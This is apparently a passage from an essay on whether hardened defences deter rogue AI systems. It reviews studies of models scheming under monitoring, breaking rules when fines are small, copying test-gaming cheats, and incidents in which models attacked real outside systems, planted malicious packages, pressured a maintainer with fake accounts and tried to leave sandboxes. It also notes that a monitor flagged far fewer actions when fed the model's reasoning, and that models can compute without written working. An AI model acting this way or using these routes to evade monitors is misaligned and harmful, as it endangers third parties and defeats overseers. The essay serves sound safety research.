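Accurate beliefs about a defence dissuade an AI only if they affect what it does. Some systems might attack whenever they see an opening, or keep trying until something stops them. To find out whether a model weighs its chances, researchers would have to lower its odds of succeeding at something forbidden and see whether it tries less often.

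Researchers would also have to keep the chance of being caught the same. Suppose a model works in a simulated control room and could open breakers without permission. In one version it reads that the relays reject one in ten such commands, and in the other that they reject nine in ten. The logging, the penalties and the value of a blackout are the same in both. If the model makes 40 attempts in 100 runs against the weak relays and five against the strong ones, the lower odds of success have dissuaded it. If it makes 40 against each, the relays block commands but do not deter it. If the researchers had also improved the logging, the model might have held back to avoid being caught, which would be a response to the threat of punishment.

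The researchers have to count attempts, not successes, because strong relays reduce successes whether or not they dissuade the model. They also need a model that misbehaves at some odds of success. A model that never touches the breakers may just be obeying its instructions, which would not restrain a rogue AI.

### Experiments on getting caught

The experiments that come closest to testing this varied the risk of detection or punishment. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 run a simulated share portfolio. Under pressure from its manager, it traded illegally on inside information and concealed its reasons. Scheurer's team also varied the model's perceived risk of being caught. But the inside tip was good, so there was little doubt that the trade would make money.

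*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models in 400 simulated workplaces. In one, the model audits a bank's computers, has a long-term goal of making itself hard to remove, and is given a hint about how to do so. In some runs the instructions added that someone was monitoring the model's actions but not its thoughts. With this addition, scheming rose from 77 to 82 per cent of runs for o4-mini, from 71 to 76 per cent for o1 and from 63 to 69 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two Qwen models schemed in nearly every run, whether or not they were told of monitoring.

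Differences of about five percentage points could be partly chance, and the automated judge overcounted scheming, since about one in six of the runs it flagged looked innocent to human readers. The instructions also gave the models their goals, and adding a goal changed how often they schemed far more than monitoring did. The models schemed in 22 to 32 per cent of runs without a goal, pressure or a hint, but four of them schemed in 74 to 81 per cent when given a goal but no pressure or hint.

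Stated penalties had larger effects in an experiment reported in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026). Twelve models had to buy toner cartridges for a company while following an environmental regulation. The cheapest supplier with the required certificate charged $5,200 and the cheapest without it charged $2,800, so obeying cost an extra $2,400. In some runs, the models read that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, which made breaking the rule cheaper on average. In other runs, the same models read that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, which made obeying cheaper if the chance of an audit was above one in three.

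Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed a direct order in every run when nobody mentioned a fine, in 34 per cent of runs with the small fine, and in every run with the large one. The difference between the two fines suggests that the model weighed the penalty, but if it had done only that, it would have disobeyed most often with no fine at all. The small fine seems to have made the model treat disobedience as something it could pay for, as fines for lateness once did with parents at a group of nurseries. Publishing an attacker's odds of success might similarly encourage an AI that would otherwise have obeyed a rule to consider whether breaking it is worth the risk.

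Other models hardly responded to the fines. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B obeyed a direct order at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever the fine. A tight deadline, by contrast, cut obedience to 9 per cent or less in all twelve models when the instructions only mentioned the regulation and the small fine. The deadline changed neither the fine nor the chance of an audit. In all the tests, the purchase itself went through. Okamoto and colleagues raised the fine and the chance of an audit together, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two.

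Even models that try to weigh their chances may do it badly. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a simulated market that tolerated a small amount of dishonesty. A language model acting as a merchant had instructions to lie only within that limit, but it could not judge where the limit was. It fabricated 47 to 77 per cent of its claims and ruined its reputation.

None of these experiments varied only the chance that a forbidden act would succeed. The gambles that Zhang and colleagues used to train cautious models do vary the odds of success, but the choices are permitted and the probabilities are written out. They show that a model can use odds when asked to, whereas denial requires it to estimate the odds of a forbidden act and weigh them unprompted.

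### Copying a cheat that failed

A study of cheating by AI agents comes somewhat closer, because many of the agents could see whether an earlier cheat had worked. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of a model. About 16,000 used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Most agents received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents were told not to write code to suit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated.

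Agents in teams could also open a file containing their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work. In another experiment, 96 per cent copied an accepted cheat. That fell to 68 per cent with an added line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate.

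Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the code. The reviewer approved only one of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34 per cent) that saw those cheats and their labels also cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That is a little too strong, since 34 per cent is far below 94 per cent, although the figures come from separate experiments. The rate is still about five times that of agents working alone.

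The "rejected" label may not have convinced the agents that copying the cheat would fail, because they saw complete code that passed the faulty test and could run the visible tests themselves. The line about the audit mentioned a penalty as well as a reversal, so it may have discouraged cheating as a threat would. The "accepted" label may also have worked as permission. Even with no cheat to copy, one sentence saying that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests raised cheating from 4 agents in 68 to 30 in 68.

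Others can still learn how to attack from a failed attempt. If a utility publishes the details of an intrusion that its relays stopped, another AI may learn the method and conclude that a small change would make it work.

The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, never copied it and reported the faulty test every time. It probably followed the rule regardless of its chance of success, so its honesty is no evidence that low odds would deter a model inclined to cheat.

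### Four attacks on real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. In these tests, a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They were also running without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

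Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant malicious code in PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It took more than a thousand actions looking for an email address and a phone number to register with. It then published its package, and 15 outside machines installed it, all probably belonging to security companies that check new software. One of the machines leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

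An unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, concluded that the internet it had reached was a sealed replica, and broke into neighbouring systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its assigned target without success for about 1,800 actions, then found a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded users' data and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept the session open. The model went on to take over an outsider's machine.

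To find out what might have restrained the models, Anthropic edited the records of the incidents and reran the models from points just before they did harm.

| Model | What the researchers added | Reruns in which the model continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
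| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A forceful note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

In the reruns with signs of reality, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real 88 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent without those signs, but it attacked just as often. When separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at each result from the incident on its own, they judged 79 per cent to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic describes the two faults as biased reasoning and recklessness.

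Hints that a target was real therefore restrained neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 4.7, and only a plain statement that it was real stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. The reruns do not test denial directly, because they concern whether a target is real rather than whether an attack on it will succeed. But denial, like restraint in the reruns, requires an AI to notice evidence and change its plans. A model that explains away signs that a company is real to finish its task might explain away a hardened relay for the same reason.

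The models also did not give up when they had a poor chance of succeeding at the assigned task. In three of the four incidents, they attacked outsiders only after their own target had withstood them or become unreachable. This resembles displacement, except that the models moved to victims they had not been told to attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something similar when an error made one of its cybersecurity tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

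In a separate incident in July, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

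### Reckless, or with nothing to lose

Models that can weigh their chances might still persist like this. A model that doesn't find the flag fails the exercise whether or not it attacked anyone. If its only goal is to find the flag and it expects no penalty for trying, its break-even chance of success is zero, so given that goal it is rational to try any route that might work.

One of Anthropic's reruns supports this explanation. The researchers changed the unreleased model's instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In the decision rule's terms, this gave it a peaceful alternative. The model then quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the same offer came after the model had started to consider whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time.

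Other reruns are harder to explain as the system weighing its chances. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Its chances had not changed over those three turns, so it seems to have carried on partly because it had already started.

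Hardening cannot deter an AI that loses nothing by failing or one that ignores the evidence, but both still have to get past the defences. PyPI's registration checks delayed Mythos 5 for more than a thousand actions, regardless of what it believed about them, and PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour.

Defences that depend on the AI's own account of what it is doing are less reliable. Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about half of the model's actions when it was not given the model's reasoning, but only about 1 per cent when it was given that reasoning, which contained repeated claims that the environment was simulated.

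A reckless AI will make more attempts than a careful one, so defences have to hold more often, but a reckless AI is also easier to notice. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide what they were doing, whereas a calculating attacker would have had good reason to.

The banner that held back Opus 4.7 had a much larger effect than the legal warnings that Maimon and colleagues showed to human intruders. Opus 4.7 had assumed it was allowed to attack the company, and the banner corrected that mistake. A rogue AI, which already knows it is acting against human control, would learn nothing from such a notice.

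### Models that play nuclear powers

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy, observed leading models making decisions in simulated nuclear crises and reported that their reasoning was sophisticated. Earlier writers had mostly had to theorise about how AI systems would behave under such pressure. If models can reason about an opponent's threats and intentions, they probably have many of the abilities needed to estimate the strength of a defence.

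But a model playing a state differs from a rogue AI in ways that make deterrence look easier. The exercise gives the model a country to protect and an opponent it can identify, so within the game it has something to lose and can be a target of retaliation. Its training data also includes many accounts of how leaders behaved in real crises, and it may imitate them. A rogue AI would be pursuing its own goals and might have no territory or population to protect. It would also face real consequences, whereas the model loses nothing of its own if its imaginary country is destroyed. Careful reasoning in a crisis game is therefore stronger evidence that a model can weigh risks than that it habitually does.

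AI agents have done less well in games with simpler rules. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each player did better by keeping their own. When human players could punish those who contributed too little, contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens. The same option did not raise contributions among AI agents, which fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

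### When a model suspects a test

If someone ran the control-room experiment and the model suspected a test, it would be hard to interpret a decision to leave the breakers alone. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96 per cent of cases in one alignment evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

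A model can consider that it may be being tested without being sure of it or acting on it. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audits. Researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge how often awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. They found this in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

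A model that suspects it is being watched may behave well because it expects to be caught. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, however, Mythos 5 and the unreleased research model used the idea that they were in a simulation as a reason to carry on.

Suspicion also makes it harder to hold the chance of detection fixed. The instructions may describe the same logging in both versions of the control room, but a model that suspects a test will assume that researchers are reading everything. Suppose the model is 90 per cent sure that the grid is fake and expects to gain nothing from attacking a fake one. If the relays would give it a 40 per cent chance of success against a real grid, its overall chance of a real success is 4 per cent. With stronger relays that cut the 40 per cent to 5, its overall chance is 0.5 per cent. If its break-even chance is 5 per cent, it will leave both grids alone.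 The researchers might conclude that the model is safe, or that the strength of the relays makes no difference to it, even though it would attack the grid with weaker relays if it were sure that the grid was real.

Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model writes its calculations down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working. The hardest would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest that earlier models could solve this way. Estimating the odds of a break-in is a different task, but a model with this ability may be able to do much of it without writing it down.

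Evidence gathered outside tests avoids some of these problems, but it is scarce, and the conditions are hard to control. Even Anthropic's four incidents are ambiguous. Mythos 5 and the research model wrote that they were in a simulation when they were attacking real systems, and the other two models treated their targets as part of the exercise.

### Whether more capable systems will calculate better

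Supporters of denial can reply that these are early systems, and that an AI able to threaten a power grid will judge its chances much better. An AI that keeps wasting effort on hopeless plans is unlikely to succeed at the long and difficult ones a takeover requires. Kokotajlo's argument about patient AIs relies on a similar expectation. If that expectation is right, reckless attacks are a temporary problem, and defences will deter more as AIs improve.

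Some evidence suggests that AI systems weigh their chances before they act. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. GPT-4o agents joined the group that punished free-riders and cooperated, while agents trained to reason at length chose the group without punishment and exploited it. The reasoning agents evidently paid more attention to their incentives. But they responded to enforcement by going where there was none, which is a form of displacement.

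Anthropic's newer models also reason with less bias than Mythos 5 did. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 for biased reasoning, Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos 5 an average of about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 less than 2. They also tested eight models, listed here roughly from older to newer, in simulations that recreated the conditions of the incidents.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
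|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, have fallen. Harmful actions in the hacking exercise have not declined steadily in newer models, and Mythos 5 was far worse than the older Opus 4.6. The figures probably overstate how often such behaviour would arise in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke it.

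Anthropic suspects that the improvement since Mythos 5 came from changes to training, including more exercises that teach models to behave well. If so, the newer models hold back because they are more scrupulous, and better calculation may have little to do with it. A rogue AI might be just as capable but lack those scruples, and the newer models' restraint would then be a poor guide to what it would do when it was unlikely to succeed.

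Larger AI systems do not necessarily respond better to incentives, either. In the game with the shared pot, the possibility of punishment did not raise contributions among AI agents of any size tested. This is limited evidence, because the game measured cooperation under the threat of punishment, and even its largest agents may be far less capable than a system that could attack a grid.

Training may even teach a model to ignore its chances of failure. A model practising on programming problems can usually try again after a mistake, and a failed attempt is often penalised no more than giving up. In that setting, it should keep trying however poor its odds are. Researchers could test whether the habit persists under heavier penalties by giving a model a forbidden shortcut and varying the penalty for each failed attempt.
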